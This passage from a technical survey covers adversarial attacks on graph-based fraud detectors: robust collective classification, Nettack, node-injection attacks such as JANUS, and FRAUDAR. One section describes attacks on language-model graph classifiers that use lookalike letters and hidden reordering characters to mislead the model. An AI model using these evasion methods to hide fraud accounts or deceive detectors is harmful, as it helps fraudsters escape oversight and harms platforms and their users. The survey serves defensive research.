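- 0 ≤ eᵢⱼ ≤ 1 and Σ (1 − eᵢⱼ) ≤ D⁻
- zᵢⱼᵏ ≤ yᵢᵏ, zᵢⱼᵏ ≤ yⱼᵏ and zᵢⱼᵏ ≤ eᵢⱼ

Duality then combines the two levels into a single convex quadratic program, again as in CACC. One dual variable acts as a penalty on each deletion.

The fractional adversary is at least as strong as the real one, so the defender minimises an upper bound on the loss the real adversary can cause. If the fractional adversary's best solution contains only whole numbers, the bound is exact and the weights are optimal.

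### How tight is the bound?

Allowing fractional values can give the adversary an advantage that no real attack has. Suppose two linked malicious accounts each have a "bad" score of 1 and a "good" score of 0, and the link has weight 1. The true labelling scores 3. Labelling both accounts good scores 1 and makes two mistakes, so the shortfall is 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. If the adversary cuts the link, the shortfall is still 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and no other labelling raises it above 0.

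The fractional adversary instead cuts half the link and labels each account half bad and half good. The attributes contribute ½ + ½ = 1 to the wrong labelling. Although only half the link is left, it contributes ½ for agreement on "bad" and ½ for agreement on "good". The wrong labelling therefore totals 2, and the true one 2.5. The two half-mistakes count as one, so the shortfall is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the defender trains against a loss that cannot occur.

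Zhou and Vorobeychik limit the size of this gap by converting the fractional attack back into a real one, using a randomised method adapted from Kleinberg and Tardos. Each round randomly draws one of the K labels, a decision to keep or delete links, and a threshold β between 0 and 1. Every unlabelled node whose fraction for that label is at least β receives the label, and every undecided link whose fraction for that decision is at least β receives the decision. The rounds continue until every node has a label and every link has a decision.

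A node ends up with label k with probability yᵢᵏ, and a link survives with probability eᵢⱼ. It is harder to guarantee that both ends of a link receive label k and the link survives. In any one round, all three happen together with probability zᵢⱼᵏ/2K, because there are 2K equally likely combinations of label and decision. The probability that the round decides at least one of the two labels or whether the link survives is at most (K + 4)/2K. Dividing the first probability by the second shows that the joint event happens with probability at least zᵢⱼᵏ/(K + 4). On average, the real attack therefore keeps at least 1/(K + 4) of the wrong labelling's link reward (one sixth for two labels) and loses nothing on the other terms.

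The bound on the defender's loss follows from this. The minimum of the approximate objective exceeds the minimum of the true one by at most

(K + 3)/(K + 4) · C · |E| · ε

where |E| is the number of links and ε is the largest link weight in the ideal classifier. If the adversary can also add links, |E| becomes |E| + K·D⁺.

This is a loose guarantee. Existing links can add at most |E|ε to a labelling's score, and with two labels the bound allows an error of five sixths of that amount. For the weights in the three-account network, the same reasoning allows a gap of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 between the fractional and the real adversary. The actual gap is 0, however many of the three links the adversary may cut. In the two-account example, the bound is 0.83 and the gap is 0.5. Zhou and Vorobeychik did not measure the gap in their experiments, so its usual size is unknown. The bound also applies to the training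 objective and does not limit the number of misclassified nodes.

The proof also leaves a problem unresolved, because the rounding respects the budget only on average. Two half-cut links use up a budget of one deletion, but the method applies the same threshold to all links in a round, so it can delete both. A later step picks the best D⁻ deletions for the rounded labelling, and the proof assumes that these do at least as much damage as those made by the rounding. That need not be true if the rounding deleted more than D⁻ links.

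A tighter program looks possible. Two accounts cannot agree on both "bad" and "good" at once, so the zᵢⱼᵏ of each link should add up to at most eᵢⱼ. This constraint would remove the false shortfall in the two-account example.

With two labels, an exact solution exists for an adversary that incurs a fixed penalty per deletion, as in the CACC proof. For any given labelling, the adversary deletes the links that hurt it by more than the penalty. Each link's contribution then depends only on the two accounts' labels, and is never higher when they disagree than when they agree. The remaining problem is an ordinary AMN, which a minimum-cut algorithm can solve. The obstacle that Torkamani identified therefore comes from treating links as nodes, and disappears if the adversary chooses deletions after the labels are set. As with CACC, a fixed limit on the number of changes would still give only an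 upper bound.

### Tests on four networks

Zhou and Vorobeychik tested the method on Reuters news articles, university web pages from the WebKB collection, and papers from the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer. They turned each into a two-class problem because AMN training is exact only for two labels. They gave the classifier either a rich or a poor set of words to vary how much it depends on links.

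| Network | Class to find | Nodes | Links | Rich attribute set | Poor attribute set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Trade | 862 | 1,860 | 200 most frequent words | 200 random words from the top 600 |
| WebKB | Student pages | 877 | 2,282 | 300 random words | 200 random words |
| Cora | Probabilistic methods | 852 | 838 | All 1,433 words | 600 random words |
| CiteSeer | Agents | 1,192 | 953 | 1,000 random words | 500 random words |

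In Cora and CiteSeer, the links are citations. In Reuters and WebKB, each document has links to the three documents with the most similar text.

The results are averages over 20 random splits of each network into training and test halves. The defender did not know how strong the attack would be, so it chose C and the budget for robust training by cross-validation against a simulated adversary that changed 10% of the links in the validation data. The test attacks ranged from weak to strong. Some used the solution to the adversary's linear program, rounded to whole links, and either only deleted links or also added them. Others deleted random links within a class and added random links between classes.

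Before the adversary changed any links, the ordinary AMN was more accurate than a linear support vector machine (SVM) that used only the words and so was unaffected by changes to links. After the adversary changed a small share of them, the AMN became less accurate than the SVM. The AMN tended to lose more accuracy with the poor attribute sets, where it depended more on links.

The robust AMN's accuracy fell much more slowly in every setting, and it stayed above the SVM's even after the adversary had changed a fairly large share of the links. The comparison with the SVM is more informative, because a defender who fears attacks on links can always set the link weights to zero and get a classifier much like the SVM. Robust training is useful only if it beats that option. It did here, so the classifier was still getting useful evidence from the damaged network.

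However, the attacks may have been weaker than the best possible attacks. As in CACC's tests, they maximised the margin shortfall rather than the number of errors, and rounding can weaken an attack.

### Comparison with graph convolutional networks

Zhou and Vorobeychik also compared the robust AMN with a graph convolutional network (GCN). They used a 2019 attack by Zügner and Günnemann that poisons the graph a GCN learns from, and applied it separately to the training and test graphs. The robust AMN therefore trained on an altered graph, although its training method allows only for changes made after training.

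Its accuracy stayed almost the same even after large changes to the links, while the GCN's fell sharply. Adversarial training did not enable the GCN to withstand the attack. The attack designed for AMNs also lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy, though generally by less than the attack designed for GCNs.

This comparison favours the AMN because the poisoning attack targeted GCNs, and nobody designed one for the robust AMN. Wang and Gong's experiments with LinLBP and Nettack showed that a detector can resist an attack designed for another model and still fail against one designed to defeat it. The robust AMN's stability under this attack is therefore weak evidence that it is safer than a GCN. The earlier tests are better evidence of its robustness because they used attacks computed for AMNs.

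On clean data, the robust AMN was more accurate than the GCN on Reuters and nearly as accurate on WebKB, even though it ignored all links between the training and test halves. About 10% of the Reuters links join documents from different classes, which seems to have harmed the GCN more. To test this explanation, Zhou and Vorobeychik removed each such link with a probability of 50% or 80%. The GCN improved, and on WebKB, which already had few misleading links, it became clearly more accurate than the robust AMN. Robust training is therefore a disadvantage when the links are very reliable. Zhou and Vorobeychik consider such networks rare in practice, and a fraud detector that needs this protection is unlikely to have such reliable links.

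### Limits of the evidence

The largest network in these tests has 1,192 nodes, compared with 21 million in Wang and Gong's Twitter network. If the adversary can only delete links, the program grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links. Link additions are the bottleneck, because every pair of nodes that the adversary might link needs its own variables. A network with 10,000 malicious and 990,000 honest accounts has 9.9 billion such pairs. A practical version would have to consider only a sample of these pairs, or only those that an adversary could plausibly link, and the published bound does not cover the pairs left out.

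None of the datasets contains an adversary. In Reuters and WebKB, the links summarize the text, so changing a link would require rewriting a document, which would also change the attributes that the experiment holds fixed. Citations are closer to links that people create on purpose, but an author cannot delete someone else's citation, whereas the simulated adversary could edit links anywhere in the graph. It also had a single budget for the whole network. On Cora, a 10% budget allows about 84 changes, and the average paper has only two links, so the adversary could remove every link from dozens of papers.

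The restriction on additions and the fixed attributes matter more for fraud detection. A fraudster who buys links to honest users can also rewrite their profile the same day, and the robust AMN is not trained for that. CACC allows for a new profile but not for new links.

### Training against both kinds of change

As of late 2026, no published method appears to train a collective classifier against a simulated adversary who changes attributes and links together. The closest is the regulariser that Torkamani and Lowd introduced in 2014, six years before the robust AMN. According to Lowd, it assumes an adversary who can change up to k words and k links.

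The regulariser avoids the trouble with links because it never works out which links the adversary would change. It only needs to know how far a change can shift the counts behind the score. Adding or deleting one link changes the number of links between two "bad" accounts by at most one, and the same is true of links between two "good" accounts. If the adversary can change Bᵥ words and Bₑ links, Torkamani shows that the penalty is the larger of

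4Bᵥ × (largest word weight) and 4Bₑ × (largest link weight)

The penalty is easy to compute but very cautious. In the three-account network, cutting one link raises the largest shortfall by 1. The penalty for a budget of one link is at least 4, so the classifier is trained to withstand at least four times the damage that such a cut can do. The test on political blogs involved no adversary, so the method's value against real attacks is unknown.

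Researchers have since done more of this work on graph neural networks. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains such a network against changes to its links, attributes and internal representations. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) comes closer to collective classification because it fits a conditional random field, a probabilistic model from the same family as the AMN, to make a graph neural network's predictions more robust when links and attributes may both have changed. However, the neural network is still the classifier.

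## What does an adversary gain by changing attributes and links together?

An adversary who can change both attributes and links can choose whichever is easier to change at each step. Against some detectors, changing one also makes changes to the other more effective or harder to notice.

### One change of each kind

The joint method labels A3 bad by 6 points to 5. One edit to A3's profile lowers its "bad" score from −1 to −2, and cutting one of its links removes a point that the "bad" label received for agreement. Either change alone produces a tie, which counts as bad, but if the adversary makes both, the method no longer labels A3 bad.

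| Change to A3 | A1, A2 and A3 bad | Only A3 good | A3's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | bad |
| One profile edit | 5 | 5 | bad (tie) |
| One link cut | 5 | 5 | bad (tie) |
| One edit and one cut | 4 | 5 | good |

Two edits or two cuts would also have hidden A3, so mixing them doesn't reduce the number of changes. As long as A1 and A2 stay bad, the joint method labels A3 bad whenever

s + b − g ≥ 0

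where s is A3's own "bad" score, b is its number of bad neighbours and g its number of good ones. A profile edit lowers s, a cut lowers b and a link to an honest account raises g. Each change shifts the sum by one point, so the three are perfect substitutes.

Combining attribute and link changes helps an adversary when each further change of the same kind does more harm to the adversary's own aims. Suppose a fraudster's first edit does 1 unit of harm to the scam because it removes an unnecessary word, while the second does 4 because it removes the offer that brings in victims. Suppose also that cutting the link to one accomplice does 1 unit of harm and cutting the links to both does 5. Two edits or two cuts then do 5 units of harm, while one of each does 2.

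The changes aren't always interchangeable. To hide all three accounts, the adversary has to make "all good" score higher than "all bad". Cutting a link within the group doesn't help, because it takes a point from both totals. The adversary needs at least four edits or honest neighbours in total. For example, two edits to A1 and two honest neighbours for A2 give "all good" 5 points and "all bad" 4.

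### When one change affects the value of another

In the joint method, an edit to A3 is worth one point however many neighbours A3 has. In a graph neural network (GNN), its value depends on the links. Suppose a simple GNN gives each account the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores, and labels it good if the result is negative. A3's average is (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1, and one edit to its profile lowers this by 1/3. If A3 first cuts its link to A1, the average falls to (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and each edit then lowers it by 0.5. Edits to A3's own profile therefore have more effect after it cuts links and less after it adds honest neighbours.

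How much a new link helps the adversary also depends on the new neighbour's attributes. If A3 links to a fake account whose score x the adversary can choose, A3's average becomes (2 + 2 − 1 + x)/4, so a single link hides A3 if x is below −3. In the joint method, one neighbour can shift the comparison by at most the weight of its link, however innocent its profile looks. Averaging has no such limit, so an adversary who invents accounts can do more damage to this GNN.

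Changing attributes can also make changed links less conspicuous, and vice versa. Bayram and Cordy's detector looks for accounts whose attributes don't match those of their neighbours. A fraudster who copies an honest profile but keeps dealing with accomplices creates such a mismatch, and so does one who gains honest neighbours but keeps a suspicious profile. Changing both can remove the mismatch. Some defences for GNNs delete links between nodes with dissimilar attributes. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* that these defences need clean attributes and fail if the adversary has changed those too.

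However, an account that rewrites its profile and replaces its friends in the same week may look stranger than one that makes only one of these changes. Experiments on a single snapshot of a graph can't measure this effect.

### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues developed Nettack, the first major attack on GNNs to change attributes and links together. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) notes that another attack published at about the same time changed only links.

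Finding the best attack on a graph convolutional network (GCN) is difficult because the network is non-linear and the defender may retrain it on the altered graph. Nettack therefore plans its changes on a simpler stand-in model. A two-layer GCN computes

softmax(Â σ(ÂXW⁽¹⁾) W⁽²⁾)

X holds the attributes, Â holds the weights for averaging over neighbours, W⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾ are trained weights, σ is a non-linear function, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If we remove σ, the two weight matrices merge into one matrix W. Softmax can go too, because it doesn't change which class scores highest. That leaves

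Â²XW

which gives every node a score for each class. For a target node, Nettack computes

L = (highest score of any other class) − (score of the original class)

If L is positive, the stand-in model misclassifies the target. Nettack calculates the L that each permitted change would produce, makes the change that gives the highest L, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Because L measures the effect of both word and link changes, Nettack can compare them directly, without a preset rule for how many word changes equal one link change.

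The effect of an attribute change is simple to calculate. Adding attribute i to node u changes the gap between a wrong class c and the original class o by

[Â²]ᵥᵤ × (Wᵢ꜀ − Wᵢₒ)

where v is the target. The first factor is u's influence on the target, which is zero if u is more than two steps away. The second is how much more the attribute favours class c than class o. In the three-account network, every entry of Â is 1/3, and so is every entry of Â². An edit to A1's profile therefore moves A3's score exactly as much as the same edit to A3's own profile. In a larger, sparser network, a node's influence on the target depends on its position.

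A link change alters Â² itself. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each affected entry without recomputing the whole matrix, so Nettack can calculate the exact effect of adding or removing a link. Many other attacks use the gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change. Adding or removing a whole link is a large change, and in some of Zügner and colleagues' examples the gradient had the wrong sign.

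Nettack's main weakness as a joint attack is that it makes one change at a time. Linking a target to an accomplice may hurt the attack at first and help only after the accomplice's attributes have changed. Nettack can miss such combinations, so its results may understate what an adversary could achieve by planning both changes together.

### Limits on conspicuous changes

Zügner and colleagues restrict changes to both attributes and links. Nettack may only make link changes that pass a statistical test of whether the numbers of links per node before and after the attack could come from the same distribution. The test is so strict that it would wrongly reject 95% of the time if both sets of numbers did come from the same distribution.

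For attributes, Nettack may always remove a word, but it may add one only if that word often appears alongside words the node already has. For a node with the set of words S, the test for a new word i is

p(i | S) = (1/|S|) Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ > σ

The sum runs over the words j in S. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j appear together anywhere in the original data and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of different words that appear with j. The threshold σ is half the highest possible value of p.

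Suppose a document contains a specialised word that appears with 10 others and a common word that appears with 100. The highest possible score is (1/10 + 1/100)/2 = 0.055, and the threshold is half of that, 0.0275. A new word that has appeared only with the specialised word scores 0.05 and passes. One that has appeared only with the common word scores 0.005 and fails, because sharing a document with a very common word is weak evidence that a new word fits.

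On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers, the limit changed which words Nettack added. Without it, Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks, although no paper in that class contained the word. With the limit, the attack still succeeded using words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which already appeared in 25 and 28 papers in the class, respectively.

However, the link test applies to the graph as a whole. In the main experiments, the budget was the target's number of links plus two, enough to remove all of its links and add two new ones. That might hardly change the overall distribution, but anyone who looked at the account would notice. A word can also pass the attribute test and still make no sense in its sentence.

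### How well Nettack worked

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks and a network of political blogs. For each random split of the data, they chose 40 targets that the stand-in model classified correctly: the ten it was most confident about, the ten it was least confident about and 20 at random. The defender then trained a GCN on the altered graph. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN still classified correctly.

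| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, changing the target | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Random links from the target to other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, changing only five neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |

When Nettack could change the target itself, it fooled the GCN almost every time. It was much less effective when it could change only five randomly chosen neighbours, and even random links at the target did more damage. On the political blogs, the attack through neighbours barely worked. An adversary who controls a few of a target's contacts is therefore a much smaller threat to a GCN than one who controls the target, although the difference would disappear for attribute changes in a network as tightly connected as the three accounts.

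The changes also worked against models that Nettack was not designed to attack. A Column Network, another kind of GNN, classified only 17% of the Cora-ML targets correctly after the attack, down from 84%. The accuracy of DeepWalk, which learns only from links, fell from 82% to 2%. Nettack changed only links in that test, so at this budget an adversary didn't need to change attributes to defeat a detector that ignores them.

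Nettack could still do significant damage when given access to only the 10% of the graph closest to the target, though it needed more changes. Attacks through neighbours needed access to about 75% of the graph.

Zügner and colleagues compared versions of Nettack that changed only attributes, only links, or both on Cora-ML. Link changes raised L more than attribute changes did, and using both was the most effective, needing about three changes on average to misclassify a target. This is direct evidence that an adversary gains from combining the two, but the comparison used the stand-in model, so it doesn't show how large the gain would be against a GCN.

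### Which kind of change does more damage?

Nettack's results suggest that links matter more than attributes, but the comparison depends on how the budget counts changes. Papers in the Cora citation network have fewer than four links on average but 1,433 attributes, each recording whether a particular word is present. Changing one link can therefore alter a large part of a paper's neighbourhood, while changing one word alters only a small part of its description. Counting each as one change favours links. The result might differ for a fraud detector with a dozen numerical attributes, where a single change could make a new account look old.

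*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), the largest later comparison, only partly settles the question. It re-tested seven attacks under the same conditions, in more than 450,000 training runs, but most of the tests involved only links. In the tests of attribute changes on graphs with homophily, Nettack and the gradient-based attack FGA came first and second, as they had with links. These rankings don't show whether changing attributes or changing links is more powerful.

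In their results, Nettack changed a single link and misled a trained GCN about 28% to 34% of the target nodes on three citation networks. On two networks of Wikipedia pages with heterophily, where links mostly join nodes of different classes, Nettack succeeded on only 2% to 3% of targets, while FGA reached 62%. Nettack's strong results on citation networks therefore may not carry over to fraud networks in which fraudsters deal mainly with accomplices of another class.

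Well-connected targets were also much harder to attack. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes per target, and their attacks misled undefended GNNs about only 5% to 28% of the targets with the most links. Attacks succeeded far more often in Zügner and colleagues' experiments, where a GCN classified only 5% of targets with more than 100 links correctly after an attack. Their budget grew with the target's number of links, so Nettack could make more than 100 changes to such a target. A fixed budget is probably closer to the position of a fraudster who has to win over each new contact separately.

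### Detectors that read text

In the experiments above, attributes record only whether a word is present. Newer detectors use a language model to process a node's text, and for these, changing text does more damage than changing links, the reverse of the earlier results. Olatunji and colleagues tested two such systems, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, on citation networks. LLaGA converts a node and a sample of its neighbours into a sequence for the language model. GraphPrompter uses a GNN to summarise the neighbourhood and gives the language model this summary along with the node's own text. Both systems keep the language model fixed and train only the parts that connect it to the graph.

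The link attack, Metattack, lowers accuracy across the whole graph and could change 10% of the links. The text attacks make changes that a human reader cannot see. One replaces letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The other inserts hidden control characters that make the letters appear on the screen in a different order from the one in which they are stored. Altered characters were limited to 10% of the average text length.

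The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the changes came after training. The text row shows the reordering method, the more damaging of the two kinds of text change. The last row combines both kinds with link changes.

| Changes | CiteSeer, LLaGA | CiteSeer, GraphPrompter | PubMed, LLaGA | PubMed, GraphPrompter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Links | 50 | 56 | 73 | 77 |
| Text | 20 | 27 | 28 | 42 |
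| Links and text | 10 | 13 | 12 | 19 |

The combined attack did the most damage in every case, and its effect was close to the sum of the separate effects. For LLaGA on PubMed, the loss was 17 points from link changes, 62 from text changes and 78 from the combination. If the two attacks had mostly caused errors on the same papers, the combined loss would have been much closer to the loss from text changes alone. The comparison isn't exact because the combined attack also used the lookalike letters.

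Some of the accuracies are lower than random guessing would give. PubMed has three classes, so a guess would be right about a third of the time. This may be because these systems generate text and can give an answer that isn't one of the classes.

Hidden characters also avoid a common drawback of attribute camouflage. A spammer who deletes "cheap" and "mortgage" to get past a filter also weakens the advertisement. With hidden characters, the customer still sees the original message while the detector receives different text. Olatunji and colleagues chose the characters by how badly they disrupted a translation into French, so the adversary did not need access to the detector.

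Text changes did less damage when the systems trained on the altered data. Reordering lowered LLaGA's accuracy on PubMed to 67% in that case, compared with 28% when the changes came after training. A detector that regularly retrains on current data may therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

LLaGA reserves a fixed number of places for each node's neighbours, for example ten, and fills any empty ones with placeholders. An adversary can also attack LLaGA by replacing these placeholders with distant, well-connected nodes unrelated to the target. When Olatunji and colleagues did this after training, accuracy fell from 89% to 30% on Cora and from 71% to 24% on CiteSeer, but only from 90% to 76% on PubMed. New accounts would presumably be the most exposed because they have the most empty places.

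These experiments used Vicuna and Llama 2, two language models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. The choice between them made little difference, but a current model might handle disguised characters better. The experiments also didn't test an adversary who rewrites a text to read like an honest user's, which would leave no strange characters to find.

### Adding new accounts

Most of these attacks alter existing nodes. Node injection is often more realistic, because an adversary can register new accounts but cannot make two honest users end their friendship.

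Xu, Du and Zeng asked whether an adversary could use new accounts to make linearized loopy belief propagation (LinLBP) classify both those accounts and 100 existing malicious targets as benign. LinLBP spreads scores from labelled nodes. The adversary may link each new account to at most K others, and no existing account may receive more than 20 new links. They used the Enron and Facebook networks from Wang and Gong's study, where the malicious half of each network is a copy of the honest half.

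The new accounts act as relays. Each one links to honest accounts, whose negative scores make it look benign, and to targets, to which it passes on part of this effect. Honest users therefore never have to accept a link from a target. But the defender treats new accounts as slightly suspicious and gives each a prior score of 0.1. With a link weight of 0.01, a new account's score is

0.1 + 0.01 × (sum of its neighbours' scores)

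so it counts as benign only if its neighbours' scores add up to less than −10. An adversary that gives a new account too many links to targets, whose scores are positive, leaves it looking malicious and useless as a relay. With too few such links, the new account looks benign but barely affects the targets. The best share of links to targets was about half on Enron and 40% on Facebook.

On Enron, 90 new accounts with 40 links each hid all 100 targets and themselves. On Facebook, the attack hid at most about half of the targets. Facebook is the denser network, and the adversary could not cut the targets' existing links to other malicious accounts.

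Adding more accounts sometimes made the attack less effective. For some values of K, no Facebook targets escaped detection when the attacker added 130 or more accounts. By then, the most useful honest accounts had reached their limit of 20 new links, so later fakes had to link to less useful ones. Limiting how quickly any one account can gain new contacts may therefore weaken a large attack, though it did not stop smaller ones.

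The attack also worked when the adversary had limited knowledge. On Enron, an adversary with 50 new accounts still hid 80% of the targets when it knew only 40% of the training labels and assumed a link weight three times too high.

The number of links required is a more serious obstacle. In the successful Enron attack, the 90 accounts had about 1,800 links to targets, or 18 per target, and another 1,800 mostly to honest accounts. At the 26% acceptance rate on Renren, the second 1,800 links alone would take about 6,900 friend requests. Xu and colleagues assume that users who want to expand their networks will readily accept requests.

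This attack also makes little use of attributes. LinLBP ignores profiles, and the defender rather than the adversary sets the prior score of 0.1. The attack therefore shows what new links can do without camouflage. Against a detector that uses profiles, an adversary would also have to invent convincing attributes.

### Bots and fraud gangs

Two studies apply node injection to GNNs that detect bots and fraud. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) studies bots on Twitter. The adversary adds a new bot linked to an existing one, to get both past the detector. The attack first searches for an internal representation of the new bot that would mislead the detector. It then works back to profile attributes that would produce that representation, because an adversary can edit a profile but cannot directly edit the representation.

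Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulate gangs trying to hide several members at once from detectors of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. Their method, MonTi, generates the attributes and links of all the injected nodes together, whereas most earlier methods chose them one after another. A link and the attributes that make it useful can therefore appear at the same time, which avoids the problem with Nettack's step-by-step search. MonTi can also give some injected nodes more links than others. It outperformed earlier injection attacks in their tests.

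### JANUS

An injected node that does a lot of damage may still be easy to remove if it looks out of place. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tries to mislead a GNN detector with nodes that resemble the rest of the graph. A neural network generates the new node's attributes from the target's surroundings, then uses them to choose a link. It receives a reward when the detector becomes less accurate on the target and a penalty when the new attributes differ too much from those of well-connected nodes nearby. A second network learns to tell altered graphs from real ones, and the first also learns to fool it.

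The main test allowed only one new node and one link per target. The table shows the percentage of targets that a two-layer GCN misclassified on six of the eight graphs.

| Graph | Attributes | No attack | Best earlier attack | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | yes-or-no | 19 | 39 | 61 |
| CiteSeer | yes-or-no | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| Amazon Photo | yes-or-no | 18 | 34 | 41 |
| PubMed | numerical | 22 | 73 | 90 |
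| Wiki-CS | numerical | 18 | 86 | 92 |
| OGB-Products | numerical | 23 | 97 | 99 |

JANUS and the best earlier attacks did more damage on the graphs with numerical attributes. In the averaging example, the adversary needed a neighbour with a score below −3, which is easier to create by setting numbers freely than by switching words on or off. This may explain the difference, but the graphs also differ in other ways. Fraud detectors often use numerical attributes, such as amounts and account ages, so the higher damage figures may be more relevant to them.

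On OGB-Products, the new nodes were also hard to spot. A standard anomaly detector ranked a random injected node as more unusual than a random real one 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. For an earlier attack with its own camouflage, the figure was 90%. This detector looks for unusual attributes, though, and one that checks whether a node's attributes match those of its neighbours might do better.

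Camouflage also made the attack more effective. On CiteSeer, the full method caused 67% of targets to be misclassified. This fell to 58% without the penalty on unusual attributes, 53% without the second network and related constraints, and 43% without any camouflage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that camouflage directly helps an attack succeed. But a restriction cannot improve the best possible attack, because an unrestricted adversary could make the same choices. More likely, the restrictions guided the search towards good attacks it would otherwise have missed. A better search without camouflage might do at least as well against a GCN that doesn't check for unusual nodes.

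The adversary in these tests doesn't know the detector's parameters, but it must know the probabilities the detector gives to each class, because its reward depends on how much the detector's loss rises. Training can run for up to 10,000 rounds. A fraudster usually learns only whether a platform has blocked an account, and may lose another account with each failed attempt. None of the eight graphs contains fraudsters, and the tests assume that the node JANUS chooses will accept the link. The tests show how fragile an undefended GCN can be when an adversary designs a neighbour for a particular target, but not how often real fraudsters could do this.

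## How do fraud detectors cope with the camouflage seen in practice?

Most of the attacks described so far were simulations in which researchers chose the disguise. Records of real fraud show which disguises fraudsters use, but only against the detectors of the time. Several methods for dealing with camouflage do well on these records, but there is much less evidence about what happens once fraudsters react to them.

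### What the records show

On Renren, fake accounts had far more links to normal users than to each other, mostly because they were seeking an audience rather than attempting relation camouflage. Yang and colleagues checked when 1,000 of the fakes had gained each of their friends, and found that links to other fakes were scattered almost at random over each account's life. If the owners had linked their fakes on purpose, those links should have come first, before the requests to strangers. Fraudsters used commercial tools to find popular users to befriend, and these tools sometimes picked other fakes by accident.

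Dou and colleagues looked for camouflage in 45,954 Yelp reviews and 11,944 Amazon reviewers. In the table, label similarity is the share of a fraudulent node's neighbours that are also fraudulent. Attribute similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, is averaged over all links.

| Data | What a link means | Label similarity | Attribute similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Same author | 90% | 0.83 |
| Yelp | Same product and month | 5% | 0.79 |
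| Yelp | Same product and star rating | 5% | 0.77 |
| Amazon | Reviewed the same product | 19% | 0.61 |
| Amazon | Gave the same star rating within a week | 4% | 0.64 |
| Amazon | Very similar review texts | 3% | 0.71 |

Dou and colleagues interpret low label similarity as successful camouflage. But only 14.5% of the Yelp reviews are fraudulent, so a fraudulent review would have few fraudulent neighbours even if they were chosen at random. Reviewers also do not choose these links directly. The table is better evidence that attribute similarity is a poor guide to which neighbours share a label. On Yelp, attribute similarity is almost the same for the first two kinds of link, while label similarity falls from 90% to 5%.

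In the data Bayram and Cordy used, phishing wallets were less similar to their neighbours than legitimate wallets were, with an average similarity of 0.22 against 0.30. But banned Reddit users were slightly more similar to their neighbours than other users were, with an average of 0.71.

The strongest claim about real camouflage concerns WeChat Pay (also called Weixin Pay), where *Grad* describes fraudsters who build up a normal transaction history and commit fraud only occasionally, at random times. It calls this "Adaptive Camouflage" because the fraudsters imitate the data that the platform collects. The data cover 441,640 users, 0.33% of them known fraudsters. Fraudsters were 83.2% similar to benign users, which according to *Grad* leaves a fraud signal of only 16.8%. The similarity in the Amazon data was 41.8%.

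That last figure is 100 minus 83.2, and *Grad* doesn't explain exactly how it computes the similarity. An SVM using only attributes still ranked a random fraudster above a random benign user 87% of the time (an AUC of 87%, where guessing would give 50%), so the figure doesn't mean that a detector has only 16.8% of the useful information left. The similarity may partly reflect selection. WeChat Pay's blacklists and fixed rules block the obvious fraudsters first, so those who remain would look fairly normal even if none of them had changed their behaviour.

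Detection is much harder without labelled examples. *CAMERA* (2026) presents a detector for fraudsters who hide their intent in ordinary-looking text. Its AUC was the highest of the methods compared on all four datasets, but only 58% to 65%. *CAMERA* attributes the difficulty to this camouflage, which makes real fraudsters harder to find than the artificial anomalies in many benchmarks.

### FRAUDAR: looking for dense groups

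Someone who sells fake followers has to deliver them. If 50 fake accounts all follow the same 100 customers, they create an unusually dense block of links, and following a few celebrities as well doesn't remove it. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that searches for such blocks. The graph has two kinds of node: users, and the objects they link to, such as products they review or accounts they follow. The algorithm looks for the set S of users and objects with the highest score

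g(S) = (1/|S|) Σ 1/log(dⱼ + 5)

The sum runs over all links from a user in S to an object j in S. Here dⱼ is the number of links to object j, including those from users outside S, and |S| is the number of nodes in S. The method can also add other evidence, such as suspicious review text, to the score.

The logarithm gives less weight to links to popular objects, which attract many honest users. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) compares two objects that each have 100 links from a suspicious group. One has no other links, and the other has 900 more from outside the group. With natural logarithms, each link to the first object counts 0.21 and each link to the second counts 0.14.

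Links to honest objects don't lower the score of a fraud group. Suppose S contains the fakes and their customers. A link from a fake to a celebrity leads out of S, so it isn't in the sum, and it doesn't change dⱼ for any customer. If the weight of a link depended on how many links its user makes, a fake could lower the score by adding innocent links. A GNN that averages over neighbours has a similar weakness.

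Trying every set would take far too long, so the algorithm works greedily. It starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose remaining links have the smallest total weight. At the end, it returns the set that scored highest along the way.

For example, suppose three fakes, F1 to F3, each follow two customers, C1 and C2. Four honest users follow a celebrity, P, and F1 also follows P as camouflage. Each customer has three followers, so a link to a customer counts 1/log 8 = 0.48. P has five, so a link to P counts 1/log 10 = 0.43.

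| Nodes left | Total weight of links | Number of nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.06 | 10 | 0.51 |
| After removing the four honest users | 3.32 | 6 | 0.55 |
| After removing P | 2.89 | 5 | **0.58** |
| After removing F1 | 1.92 | 4 | 0.48 |

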